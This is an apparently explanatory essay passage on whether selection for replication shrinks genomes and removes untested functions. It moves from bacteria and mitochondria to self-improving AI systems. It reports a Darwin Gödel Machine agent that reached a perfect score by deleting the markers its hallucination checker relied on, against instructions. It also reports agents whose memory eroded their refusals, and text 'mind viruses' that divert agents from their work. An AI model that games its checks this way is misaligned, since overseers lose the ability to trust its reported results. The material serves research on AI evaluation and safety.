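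Zhang and colleagues point out that bloated code wastes tokens and slows the search. This is a problem for whoever runs such a system, but it does not automatically reduce a program's own chance of having descendants. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, writing a program used up one of the 100 iterations, whatever its length.

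## Whether fast growth shrinks the genomes of living cells

A longer genome is usually only a slight disadvantage to a living cell, though extra length is no disadvantage at all to a program in genetic programming. Tierra's ancestor spent almost all of its reproduction time copying its own instructions, so its length strongly affected how fast it reproduced. A bacterium has to build a whole second cell, and DNA is a small part of that job, so nearly everything it does is overhead in the copying-time model.

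### Why a longer chromosome need not slow growth

The bacterium *E. coli* has a circular chromosome of about 4.6 million base pairs. Two sets of enzymes start copying at the same point and move around the chromosome in opposite directions, each at roughly 1,000 base pairs per second, so a complete copy takes about 40 minutes. Yet in rich broth the cells can divide every 20 minutes, because they start a new round of copying before the previous one has finished. With a longer chromosome, more rounds would be in progress at once, but the cell could still complete one every 20 minutes, just as a bus can arrive every 20 minutes on a route that takes 40.

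The time it takes to copy the genome therefore need not limit growth, and what remains is the cost of the material. Protein makes up about half of an *E. coli* cell's dry weight and DNA about 3%. Suppose that DNA accounts for a share d of the cost of reproducing, and that a deletion removes a fraction f of the genome and changes nothing else. The growth rate then rises by a fraction of about

d·f.

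Losing 7,000 base pairs removes 0.15% of the *E. coli* genome. If DNA makes up 3% of the cell's dry weight, growth speeds up by about 0.005%. Dry weight is only a crude measure of the resources a cell uses to make DNA, but even if the estimate is several times too low, the gain is tiny. Selection for accurate copying would also do little to shrink the genome, because *E. coli* makes only about 0.002 errors each time it copies the whole genome.

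A gene takes up more of a cell's resources when the cell uses it, because the cell then has to make the protein. Deleting the gene saves those resources, but so does a mutation that switches it off and leaves the DNA in place. Some *E. coli* mutants grow faster than the normal strain in simple media because they make more of the machinery for growth and fewer of the proteins that prepare a cell for other conditions. As a result, they take longer to switch to acetate when the glucose runs out. A change in the gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, can be enough to produce this effect. Selection for speed can therefore weaken a cell's other functions without shortening its genome.

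### Fifty thousand generations of *E. coli*

Richard Lenski began the longest test of this kind in 1988 with 12 nearly identical populations of *E. coli*. Each day, his group moved 1% of every culture into fresh medium with limited glucose, which allowed about 6.6 generations a day. The procedure resembles Spiegelman's serial transfer and selects largely for fast growth, although a strain can also gain an advantage by resuming growth sooner after a transfer.

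Tenaillon and colleagues reported in 2016 that the average genome had lost roughly 60,000 base pairs after 50,000 generations. The table compares this with the RNA from Spiegelman's experiment and with the shortest programs that evolved in Tierra's instruction set four.

| Replicator | Generations | Share of the genome lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qβ RNA | About 270 doublings | 83% |
| Tierra program | As few as 400 | 72% |
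| *E. coli* | 50,000 | A little over 1% |

The best-studied case shows that even this small loss is not good evidence of selection for shorter DNA. Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, examined the loss of the genes for using ribose, a sugar absent from the medium. Mutants that could not use ribose had taken over seven of the 12 populations by generation 500 and made up at least 97% of every population by generation 2,000.

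Such a repeated loss suggests selection. To measure it, Cooper isolated seven new mutants that had lost the ribose genes and grew each one alongside its immediate ancestor in the glucose medium. On average, the mutants were 1.4% fitter than their ancestors, give or take 0.4 percentage points.

The loss was also an unusually common mutation, occurring at a rate of about 5.4 × 10^-5 per cell per generation. Point mutations anywhere in the 7,000 base pairs of ribose genes would together occur about 15 times less often, and only a small fraction of them would disable the genes. The cause was IS150, a mobile piece of DNA right next to the genes. Apparently, another copy of IS150 would insert itself nearby, and the cell would then lose everything between the two copies.

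Cooper calculated how long the mutants would take to make up half of a population. Starting from a single mutant cell, selection alone would take 1,774 generations. Mutation alone would take well over 10,000, and the two together about 780, which fits the observations best. Individual populations varied widely, probably because other mutations, each giving an advantage of about 10%, were spreading at the same time. Each of these carried along whichever version of the ribose genes was in the cell where it arose.

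The advantage probably came from silencing the ribose genes, because every deletion removed the stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading them, although Cooper could not say why silencing them helped. Having less DNA to copy does not explain the advantage. Deletions of 2,000 and 7,000 base pairs were equally beneficial, and by the estimate above, the 1.4% advantage is about 300 times what a cell would gain from having 7,000 fewer base pairs to copy.

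Selection for a smaller genome is very weak here. By the same formula, a mutant with a 0.005% advantage would need about 540,000 generations to grow from one cell to half the population, more than ten times the number analysed in the experiment so far. Other mutations would almost certainly determine the mutant's fate first.

Biologists have disagreed about whether selection also caused the milder losses of other functions. Cooper thought that most were side effects of beneficial mutations, because they occurred mainly during the early period of rapid adaptation and because three populations that had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher did not lose significantly more functions than the rest. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014) reached the opposite conclusion with data up to generation 50,000. It found that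 the populations' losses were less alike when measured by growth on each food than by respiration, the measure Cooper had used. Losses that differ between populations look more like accumulated random damage.

Evidence for selection is stronger in *Salmonella*. *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria* (2012) found that about a quarter of the deletions it examined raised fitness in at least one growth condition. After 1,000 generations in rich medium, some deletions had spread through whole populations, and recreating them substantially increased fitness. But the rate of deletion varied more than 200-fold between regions of the chromosome, so mutation strongly influences which genes selection can remove.

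### Halving a genome by hand

Engineers have removed far more DNA from bacteria than laboratory evolution has. *Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues, 2023) compared two synthetic versions of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, one with 901 genes and a minimal one with 493. Despite its shorter DNA, the minimal cell had a 57% lower maximum growth rate, and its fitness in direct competition was 53% lower. *Trimming the genomic fat* (2023) gives doubling times of about 60 minutes for the larger cell and 180 minutes for a closely related version of the minimal one.

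The designers had kept the genes a cell needs to survive and many it needs to grow reasonably well, but they weren't selecting for speed. So the comparison doesn't rule out that other deletions would make the cell faster. It does show that a gene can matter for growth even if the cell can survive without it.

Moger-Reischer and colleagues then let four populations of each type evolve for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations. The minimal cells recovered to 99.8% of the fitness of the original larger cell. The larger cells had also improved by then, so the minimal cells had not caught up with them. In both types, mutations arose that cut short a protein involved in cell division. When the researchers introduced such a mutation by changing a single codon, fitness rose by 25% in the larger cell and 14% in the minimal one, far more than any plausible saving in DNA would provide.

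The larger cells are the better test of whether selection would shorten a genome, because engineers had already shown that the cell can live without nearly half of its genome. Researchers identified 11 deletions in the four populations over 2,000 generations. Most removed one to three base pairs, and the three large ones removed 1,483, 1,495 and 7,047 base pairs. Even if all 11 had occurred in one population, they would have removed less than 1% of the genome. The cells' average diameter increased by 85%. Lenski's bacteria had also grown, by about 50% in volume over their first 2,000 generations.

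Other bacteria recover from large deletions in a similar way. *Experimental evolution for the recovery of growth loss due to genome reduction* (2024) started nine populations from an *E. coli* strain whose reduced genome slowed its growth, and kept them growing exponentially. Eight of the nine evolved clearly faster growth. *Evolution recovers the fitness of Acinetobacter baylyi strains with large deletions* (2024) traced recovery in another species partly to mutations that depended on which piece was missing, and partly to changes in genes that regulate many others. In these experiments, bacteria with shortened genomes could still evolve fast growth, but the gains came from changes to the remaining DNA.

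*Genomic Convergence toward Diploidy in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2006) followed, for 1,766 generations, yeast populations that began with one, two or four sets of chromosomes. The populations converged towards two sets, so those that began with one tended to gain DNA, whereas selection for the shortest possible genome would have kept them at one.

### Two kinds of small genome in nature

Many wild bacteria nevertheless have very small genomes, which biologists explain in two main ways. The first is selection for economy. *Pelagibacter ubique*, one of the most abundant organisms in seawater, has a genome about a fifth as long as *E. coli*'s. *Efforts to Minimise the Bacterial Genome as a Free-Living Growing System* (2023) points out that the genome has few pseudogenes (broken remains of genes) and few transposons (pieces of mobile DNA). We would expect this if selection were efficiently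 removing useless sequence.

The review describes *Pelagibacter* as growing quickly, but in laboratory culture it takes more than a day to divide. Its small cell and genome more likely help it live on few nutrients than grow quickly. A small cell with little DNA needs less nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in much of the ocean, and has more surface area relative to its volume for absorbing them. DNA also makes up a larger share of a small cell, so each deletion saves proportionally more.

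Selection can act on tiny differences when populations are enormous. By the 1/N rule of thumb, selection can favor an advantage of 0.005% only in populations larger than about 20,000. Populations of ocean bacteria easily exceed that number, but those of bacteria that live inside insects or other hosts may not, because only a few cells pass from a host to its offspring.

Genetic drift and a bias towards deletion explain the small genomes of these host-bound bacteria. Moger-Reischer and colleagues note that some have fewer than 200 protein-coding genes. The host supplies nutrients steadily, so the bacteria can do without many genes, much as Spiegelman's enzyme made the replicase gene dispensable. But drift can also remove useful genes. In a population of 1,000, selection does not reliably stop a deletion that slows growth by 0.05% from spreading. If mutation deletes more DNA than it inserts,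 as genome comparisons suggest for several bacteria, the genome shrinks even though the bacterium reproduces more slowly.

When selection is weak, drift can make a genome grow or shrink, depending on whether mutations more often add or delete DNA. One prominent theory holds that weak selection allowed useless DNA to build up in plants and animals, where mobile DNA adds a great deal of sequence. Because the host-bound genomes shrank long ago, biologists infer the causes by comparing them with free-living relatives, and any particular case may involve some combination of selection, drift and mutational bias.

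### Removing the bias in a digital world

The Avida experiments by Gupta and colleagues help separate mutation bias from selection because insertions and deletions were equally frequent. Their combined rate was 0.05 per generation, and their sizes came from the same range, up to 10% of the genome.

A bias towards deletion therefore cannot explain why genomes grew at low point mutation rates and shrank when the experimenters raised the rate. The lines of descent that led to the fittest programs at a low mutation rate included 19,262 insertions, which were usually beneficial, and 16,998 deletions, which were usually harmful.

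Even with equal rates of growth and shrinkage, a typical lineage would slowly get shorter without any selection, because a genome that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up at 99% of its original length. Genomes at low mutation rates grew despite this bias. The bias could have contributed to the shrinking at high mutation rates, but it can't explain why the outcomes differed, since it was present in both cases.

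The programs were also rewarded for calculations, which favored keeping extra code. A bacterium inside an insect may not face a similar pressure. Gupta and colleagues never varied the ratio of insertions to deletions, so their runs show that selection can change genome length without a mutation bias, but not how much such a bias contributes in nature.

### Short DNA inside mitochondria

The case for selection by length looks more promising in mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy and contain their own small DNA molecules. A cell has hundreds or thousands of these molecules, which multiply and disappear even when the cell doesn't divide. In ageing muscle and nerve cells, copies of a molecule with a large deletion sometimes come to outnumber the intact ones. These copies lack genes for energy production, but they can still spread because mitochondria fuse and share their contents,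 so the intact molecules can make up for the missing genes.

Kowald and Kirkwood (2018), in *Resolving the Enigma of the Clonal Expansion of mtDNA Deletions*, dispute the obvious explanation that the shorter molecules win because they take less time to copy. They object that copying takes less than 1% of the molecule's half-life. In the copying-time model, with a half-life of 10 days, each molecule has to be copied about once every 14 days, or 346 hours, to keep the population steady. If copying takes two hours, losing half the genome saves one hour in 346, an advantage of about 0.3%.

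In Kowald and Kirkwood's simulations, which used the same half-life, a mutant with a 10% advantage took 3.5 years to take over a cell, and one with a 100% advantage took four months. The time is roughly inversely proportional to the advantage, so a mutant with a 0.3% advantage would take more than a century. Yet mice, which live for about three years, also accumulate such deletions. Real half-lives are uncertain. *Mitochondrial DNA Variants and Common Diseases* (2019) cites estimates from days to a year, but a longer half-life would only make the advantage smaller.

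If length decided the outcome, the largest deletions should spread furthest. *Dissecting the mechanisms underlying the accumulation of mitochondrial DNA deletions* (2014) tested this in muscle fibres from patients whose mitochondrial DNA is prone to damage, and found no significant difference in deletion size between large and small defective stretches of fibre. Kowald and Kirkwood cite a similar result in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but also a study of genetically altered mice in which large deletions accumulated faster than small ones.

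Shorter molecules seem to gain an advantage when cells have to replace their mitochondrial DNA quickly. In cell cultures that had lost much of their mitochondrial DNA after treatment with ethidium bromide, molecules with deletions multiplied faster than intact ones. The copying-time model predicts this, because molecules that start a new copy soon after finishing the last one spend a larger share of their time copying, so being shorter helps them more. Differences in the wait between copies may explain why the results in culture differ from those in muscle.

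There are several other explanations for the takeovers:

- **Random drift** could produce them in humans, given enough decades. In mice and rats, it would require so many new mutations that each affected cell should contain several different deletions, whereas researchers usually find one.
- **Slower removal** would favour defective mitochondria if they did less damage to themselves. Experiments indicate that cells remove them faster than healthy ones.
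- **Loss of a brake on copying** is Kowald and Kirkwood's own proposal. Mitochondria start copying DNA from a piece of RNA that they make when reading their genes. If the products of those genes normally slow this reading, a deletion that removes the relevant gene would make copying start more often.

The third idea requires deletions to remove a particular gene, whatever their length. In a database of 245 deletions from mice, 96.3% shared a region that affects two neighbouring genes, *ND4* and *ND5*, and the same region stood out in rats, monkeys and humans. This overlap may be weaker evidence than it looks, because deletions that spare the sites where copying begins mostly fall in the same long stretch of the molecule, and large deletions there would tend to share its middle anyway. Nobody has shown directly that the proposed brake exists.

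The question was still open in 2026. In *Inferring accumulation times of mitochondrial DNA deletion mutants from cross-sectional single-cell data*, Kowald and Kirkwood (2026) discuss a newer model in which drift and differences in the density of molecules along a muscle fibre let mutants spread without being copied faster. They propose estimating how quickly deletions take over by measuring RNA in many single cells from animals of different ages. The method recovered the correct mutation rate and selective advantage from simulated cells, but they had not yet applied it to real ones.

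## What this implies for self-improving programs judged by how well they spread

Mitochondrial DNA gains little from being short because copying takes up so little of the time between one copy and the next. The same is true of most software. A self-improving program, meaning one that rewrites its own code, could nevertheless lose functions if its success depended only on how many copies of it there were. The argument runs as follows:

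1. Variants of a program pass their differences on to their copies, and some variants cost less per copy than others.
2. Computers and people supply the copying machinery, so the program doesn't need to carry it.
3. Selection does not maintain a function that has no effect on the number of copies.
4. Therefore, where only the number of copies counts, programs lose their other functions and become cheaper to copy.

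How far this applies to present software depends on what "cost per copy" includes and on why people and computers make the copies.

### What a copy costs

Sending a 10-megabyte program over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 0.8 seconds. Suppose each copy leads to another after 30 days on average, because someone first has to hear about the program and want it. Halving the program's length then saves 0.4 seconds in 30 days. The saving would be greater for a large language model. One with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes and takes about three hours to send over the same connection.

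Running a program usually costs far more than sending it. If someone runs as many copies as a fixed budget allows, the number of copies is inversely proportional to what each one costs to run. A function that accounts for a share s of the running cost then pays for itself only if it multiplies the budget that the program attracts by more than

1 / (1 − s).

| Change to the program | Gain |
|---|---|
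| Halve a 10-megabyte program | Copies itself 0.000015% faster |
| Halve a 140-gigabyte model | Copies itself 0.2% faster |
| Drop a function that takes 10% of the running cost | 11% more copies for the same money |

By the 1/N rule of thumb, selection would act reliably on the first of these gains only among more than about 6.5 million copies. Even the figure for the large model is probably too high, since a computer can send several copies at once. The pressure to reduce running costs is much stronger. A safeguard that nobody checks brings in no extra money, so any running cost makes it a disadvantage.

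Size still matters when a model is too big for a computer's memory, so developers make quantized versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. One IBM model had 13 quantized direct descendants and five fine-tuned ones, which had been trained further. Only two of these 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Quantized versions are generally much less likely to have descendants. Developers often shrink large models, but the shrinking mostly doesn't build up along a line of descent as it did in Spiegelman's tubes.

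### Who does the copying

Ordinary software relies almost completely on outside machinery for copying. A word processor contains no code to copy itself, because app stores, networks and users do that. It resembles Qβ RNA in a tube that already contains replicase, except that replicase copies any RNA with suitable ends and folds, whereas people copy a word processor because they want to write. A replicator copied by outside machinery doesn't need the ability to copy itself, and its other functions can be preserved if whoever operates the machinery values them. Cultivated maize shows both effects. It can no longer scatter its own seeds, because farmers sow them, but its ears are far larger than its wild ancestor's, because farmers wanted more to eat.

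Some self-modifying agents do carry part of their replication machinery. An agent here is a language model plus the code that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which coding agents write modified versions of their own code. A parent that can't edit code can't produce a child, and the system discards every new agent that doesn't compile or has lost the ability to edit code. Selection therefore maintains the editing code, much as it maintained the replicase gene in Ichihashi's droplets. The language model itself, the archive of agents and the procedure that chooses parents remain outside the agents' control.

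*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

It is less clear that AI models as a whole are replicators. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive. When a company trains its next model from scratch, that model inherits methods and perhaps data from the old one, but it isn't a modified copy. The argument about selection for replication speed applies most directly to the code of self-modifying agents and to open models that developers fine-tune.

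### Functions that nobody tests

A useless function can last much longer in software than in RNA. Copying a file normally doesn't change it, so a menu command that nobody uses can survive a billion downloads. But a self-improving program rewrites its code all the time, and rewriting can damage unused functions.

Suppose that each rewrite has a 1% chance of breaking a function that no test covers and no user notices. The function survives 80 rewrites in a row with probability

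0.99^80 ≈ 45%,

and 300 rewrites with a probability of about 5%. Real rewrites don't have a constant, independent chance of doing damage, but the calculation gives an idea of how quickly neglect could add up.

Even an imperfect test changes this a great deal. Suppose a test in every round removes nine out of ten programs that have lost the function, and intact programs replace them. In a large population, the share of programs without the function settles at about one in 900. This assumes that the test misses faults at random. If it always misses the same fault, programs with that fault get through every round.

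An untested function may also survive because it shares code with a tested one. In Avida, a single instruction often served several functions, so a mutation that broke an unrewarded function could also break a rewarded one.

### Three meanings of "spreads well"

A program can spread because it copies itself quickly, because people want what it does, or because it scores well on a test used to decide which programs have descendants, and each of these routes favours different programs.

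| What decides the number of copies | What selection preserves | What programs can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw copying speed | Whatever the copying machinery requires | Every other function, and length if copying is slow |
| Adoption by users | Functions that users notice and value, and low running cost | Functions whose absence users don't notice |
| A test score | Whatever the test measures | Untested functions, and tested ones if faking them is easier |

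Selection for raw copying speed is the case closest to Spiegelman's experiment, and Tierra is its clearest example in software. Applying it to present AI systems rests on analogy, because none of the AI studies below let programs compete purely on the number of copies they could make. Computer viruses are not an exception, because people write them and choose what they do.

### Adoption by users

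The family trees on Hugging Face are a large record of what happens when developers choose which models to build on. Laufer and colleagues found that descendants tend to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English. On average, a parent's model card, the page that describes a model and its uses, is also about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of descendants have cards with a phrase indicating that software generated the text.

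The drop in listed languages looks like the loss of whatever the new environment doesn't require. A developer who fine-tunes a model for English customer service has no reason to test its Finnish. But the data only cover the languages named in the models' descriptions, so they don't show that the models had forgotten any. And a developer can drop ten languages from a description in a single step, without any competition between copies.

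Comparing parents with children may also be misleading. If well-documented models attract more developers, parents will have longer model cards than their children on average because they are the models developers chose. Documentation could then help a model have descendants even though most of them have little documentation.

### Selection by test score

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents by their scores on coding benchmarks. It began with one agent that had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children. The parent examined the records of its test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code to produce a child. The system tested the child on ten benchmark tasks, on 50 more if it could still edit code, and on up to 200 in total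 if it did very well.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer language models have long surpassed the ones used in these runs, but the way selection worked is still of interest.

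The agents gained functions, including finer editing tools and the ability to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best one. Making several attempts presumably costs more to run, but neither running cost nor length affected the choice of parents. This matches measurements showing that other code written by language models mostly grew or stayed about the same length when only performance counted.

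The agents did not lose much ability on tasks that Zhang and colleagues left out of the selection test. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although it was not selected on Polyglot. An agent selected only on Python tasks was slightly better at Python and worse at other languages than one selected on all of them, but it was still much better at those other languages than the first agent. Editing files and checking one's work are useful in any programming language, so even the narrower tests covered these skills. The experiment is weaker evidence about properties that have little to do with coding, such as declining a harmful request.

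Another run shows how selecting for a test score can remove a function that the test is supposed to measure. The language model sometimes invented a result instead of using a tool, and Zhang and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this. The scoring program detected invented results using markers that the agents' code wrote into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. One line of agents reached 1.67 by finding and removing invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, which left the problem in place but kept the scoring program from detecting it.

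Removing the markers raised the score, so selection favoured their loss, whereas neglect would have removed them only by accident. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code. Cicala's programs that skipped copying during tests exploited a similar gap between the test and what the experimenters wanted, though they still had to calculate the right answers.

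*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). This is closer to success in evolution, since an agent with a mediocre score can still do well through its descendants. But the designers still choose the measure, and properties it leaves out are no better protected than before.

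### Losses without competition

Self-improving systems can lose safeguards even when no variants compete. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and collected strategies from its earlier attempts. In a separate test, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this process and 54.4% with the collected strategies in its context. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

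The model's parameters stayed the same, so the agent had not lost the ability to refuse. The notes in its memory had changed its behavior, and deleting them would presumably undo most of the change. This is more like a bacterium switching off a gene than losing it.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained themselves on coding tasks they had made up. All became less safe, and in a run of 200 training steps the decline was gradual. Because this training changed the models' parameters, the loss could be harder to reverse. The training did not reward safe behaviour, so the result fits the premise that unrewarded functions decay, but each run changed a single model rather than selecting among copies. *SEABench* (2026) criticises such studies for relying on existing benchmarks that miss slow, context-dependent failures, and proposes a test designed to show whether self-improvement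 itself caused a failure.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a theory of why training discards some distinctions. Suppose a model has to predict the next word of a text, and the right prediction depends on some hidden state of the world, such as which language the text is in. The model can treat two states as the same without predicting any worse if every context in the training data continues the same way in both. The simplest model that predicts as well as possible therefore merges all such states and keeps the rest apart. If training also favors simplicity over accuracy to some degree, it drops the distinctions that improve prediction least.

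A distinction that doesn't affect prediction thus corresponds to sequence a replicator can do without, and pressure for simplicity works like the length penalty in genetic programming. If a later task depends on a distinction the model has lost, the model makes avoidable errors. Further training on other tasks can restore the distinction. Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small models trained on three books in several languages, so it is uncertain how much of this happens in large ones. Large models also train on such varied text that few distinctions may be completely useless to them.

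### A neural network that copies itself

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, built an early neural network that had to copy itself and do something else. A quine is a program that prints its own code. The equivalent for a neural network is to output its own weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Their network received the position c of one of its weights and had to output the value θ_c stored there. Training tried to minimise

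Σ (f(c) − θ_c)² + λ·(classification error),

where f(c) is the network's output, the sum runs over all the weights it had to copy, and λ was 0.01. The other task was to recognise handwritten digits.

After 30 passes through the training data, the self-copying network recognised 90.41% of new digits. An identical network that only had to recognise digits got 96.33% right, so the self-copying one made about 2.6 times as many mistakes. Recognising digits and self-copying had to share 21,100 parameters, much as calculation and copying shared 32 bytes in Cicala's soup.

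At first the network improved at both tasks, but then its copies became steadily worse while its classification improved. RNA that copied badly disappeared from Spiegelman's tubes, whereas Chang and Lipson trained one network at a time, so bad copying only added to a total error that training could reduce more easily by improving classification. The experiment shows that copying and another task can compete for the network's capacity, but not which would win if only good copiers had descendants.

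Chang and Lipson also tested a simpler network, with no digits to recognise, that is closer to the case of shrinking replicators. They repeatedly replaced its weights with its own predictions of them, and without any other training the weights quickly went to zero. A network whose weights are all zero predicts zero for each of them, so it copies itself perfectly and does nothing else. Chang and Lipson suggest that self-copying might become equally trivial in nature if organisms had no other task. The network kept the same number of weights, though, and reached zero without competing with anything.

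*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that networks that predict their own weights hardly count as self-replicating, because outside machinery has to train them and put the predicted weights into a new network. Viral RNA also depends on outside machinery, so this dependence would not alone exclude the networks here. But they lack a population in which better copiers leave more copies. The neural programs in the 2021 paper did evolve under natural selection, which did not discard the task they were given but reduced the training they needed to learn it.

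### Text that spreads between AI agents

The most direct recent evidence on selection for spreading comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas, expressed as text, that lead AI agents to pass them on to other agents. Such a text is a parasite in the sense used for RNA and Tierra, because the agents do the copying. A language model wrote variants, and the researchers kept developing those that spread best in simulated groups of agents.

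Some of these texts diverted agents from their assigned work. But harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, more capable models tended to resist them better, and a short warning made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

In these experiments, a text's success depended on whether an agent took up its idea, not on how quickly the agent could copy the text. This is closer to adoption by users than to raw copying speed, so there is little reason to expect the texts to become as short as possible. Many of them came to share a set of themes, largely regardless of the idea they carried. Selection may have favoured these themes because they help ideas to spread, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found that texts could apparently spread without them. They suggest that language models may simply associate the themes with spreading ideas,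 in which case the themes would reflect a bias in how variants arose, like the bias towards deletion in some bacterial genomes.

### Would competition favour the wrong traits?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea of lost functions to future minds in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). People value humour, art, friendship and play. If these activities took resources without helping a mind to earn or reproduce, minds that did without them would gradually take over. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, minds hand over their mental functions one by one to specialised modules, until nobody conscious is left. He did not think this was inevitable. Displays that take a lot of resources, such as art, might survive as signals that are hard to fake, and worldwide coordination could change what evolution rewards. Avida's designers changed what evolution rewarded in their system by giving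 programs processor time for calculations.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, focuses more on traits that AI systems might gain. He argues that selection acts wherever systems compete and vary, and that it usually favours selfish species over those that help other species. AI systems that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may therefore last longer. "Selfish" need not imply intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, and gives the example of an AI that helps develop more intelligent but less understandable successors.

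The main reply is that people choose which AI systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals and argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Boudry uses the example of dogs in an essay for Human Progress. Breeders selected so strongly against aggression that most breeds are friendly. By analogy, companies and customers who want helpful, obedient AI will tend to get it.

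Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction. According to the abstract of their 2026 paper, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, people set the criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while selection arises from an open environment in "ecosystem" scenarios. They think that AI development is moving towards the second kind, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign of this. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people set the benchmarks that largely determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring. He is right about who does the selecting, but the agent that stopped writing markers also arose under a score that people had set, so selecting by benchmark doesn't guarantee the trait that people intended.

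Part of the disagreement is about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for obedience, and a platform that uses the model may then select for whatever keeps people engaged. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same bad trait. This is a good reason to doubt that selfishness will appear everywhere. It is less reassuring about a function that hardly any user checks, because people whose preferences otherwise differ all neglect it.

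They also disagree about whether selection for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues point out that breeders mostly changed traits such as milk yield that have little to do with control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which surpassed human players long ago without becoming harder to control. But unlike a chess program, which only chooses moves on a board, an agent that edits its own code can affect the test that evaluates it, as happened with the markers.

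### What breeders cannot see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, a test of 200 tasks will reveal no failure about 98% of the time, yet the system will fail about 100 times in a million uses. Selection based on this test would barely distinguish the system from a perfectly safe one.

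Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by how they looked and behaved, knowing nothing about genes. That shows people can breed for traits they see without understanding what produces them, but it doesn't help with traits they can't see. Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also unintentionally gave them breathing problems.

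Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he doubts they would cause a lasting catastrophe, partly because parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. The RNA experiments suggest that this depends on the hosts having somewhere to escape to, which they had in Bansho's droplets but not in the well-mixed tubes.

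Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They want a repeatable way to assess whether a particular system can evolve enough to need controls on its reproduction. The experiments with RNA and digital organisms suggest that such an assessment could measure, among other things, which of the system's functions affect how many copies are made and how often rewriting breaks the functions that don't.

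### When variation is intelligent

Random mutation produced the variants in the experiments with RNA, Tierra and Avida, whereas a language model can read a program, reason about it and change it for a purpose. Müller and colleagues expect this to speed up evolution. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that AI can inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful accidents. Boudry and Friederich see this capacity for foresight as a reason to think that AI development is less like natural selection.

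Developers evidently tend to change AI models in similar ways. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If changes were random, each would be closer to the parent than to the other. A trait can therefore become common even if the models that have it don't leave more descendants.

Foresight could protect functions in ways that blind mutation can't. Williams's compilers needed two mutations to improve, and the first was a disadvantage by itself, whereas a programmer could make both changes at once. A programmer can also keep a backup routine that no test has ever used, or put back one that an earlier version deleted. But foresight can also speed up losses. Someone who understands the code can easily remove a whole unused feature and leave everything else working, while chance mutation is very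 unlikely to do this in a large program.

The rewriter's goal therefore matters. If it aims only at a higher score or a lower running cost, its intelligence helps it find functions it can do without. Telling it what to keep may not be enough. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that reached the perfect score had removed the markers despite instructions not to change them.
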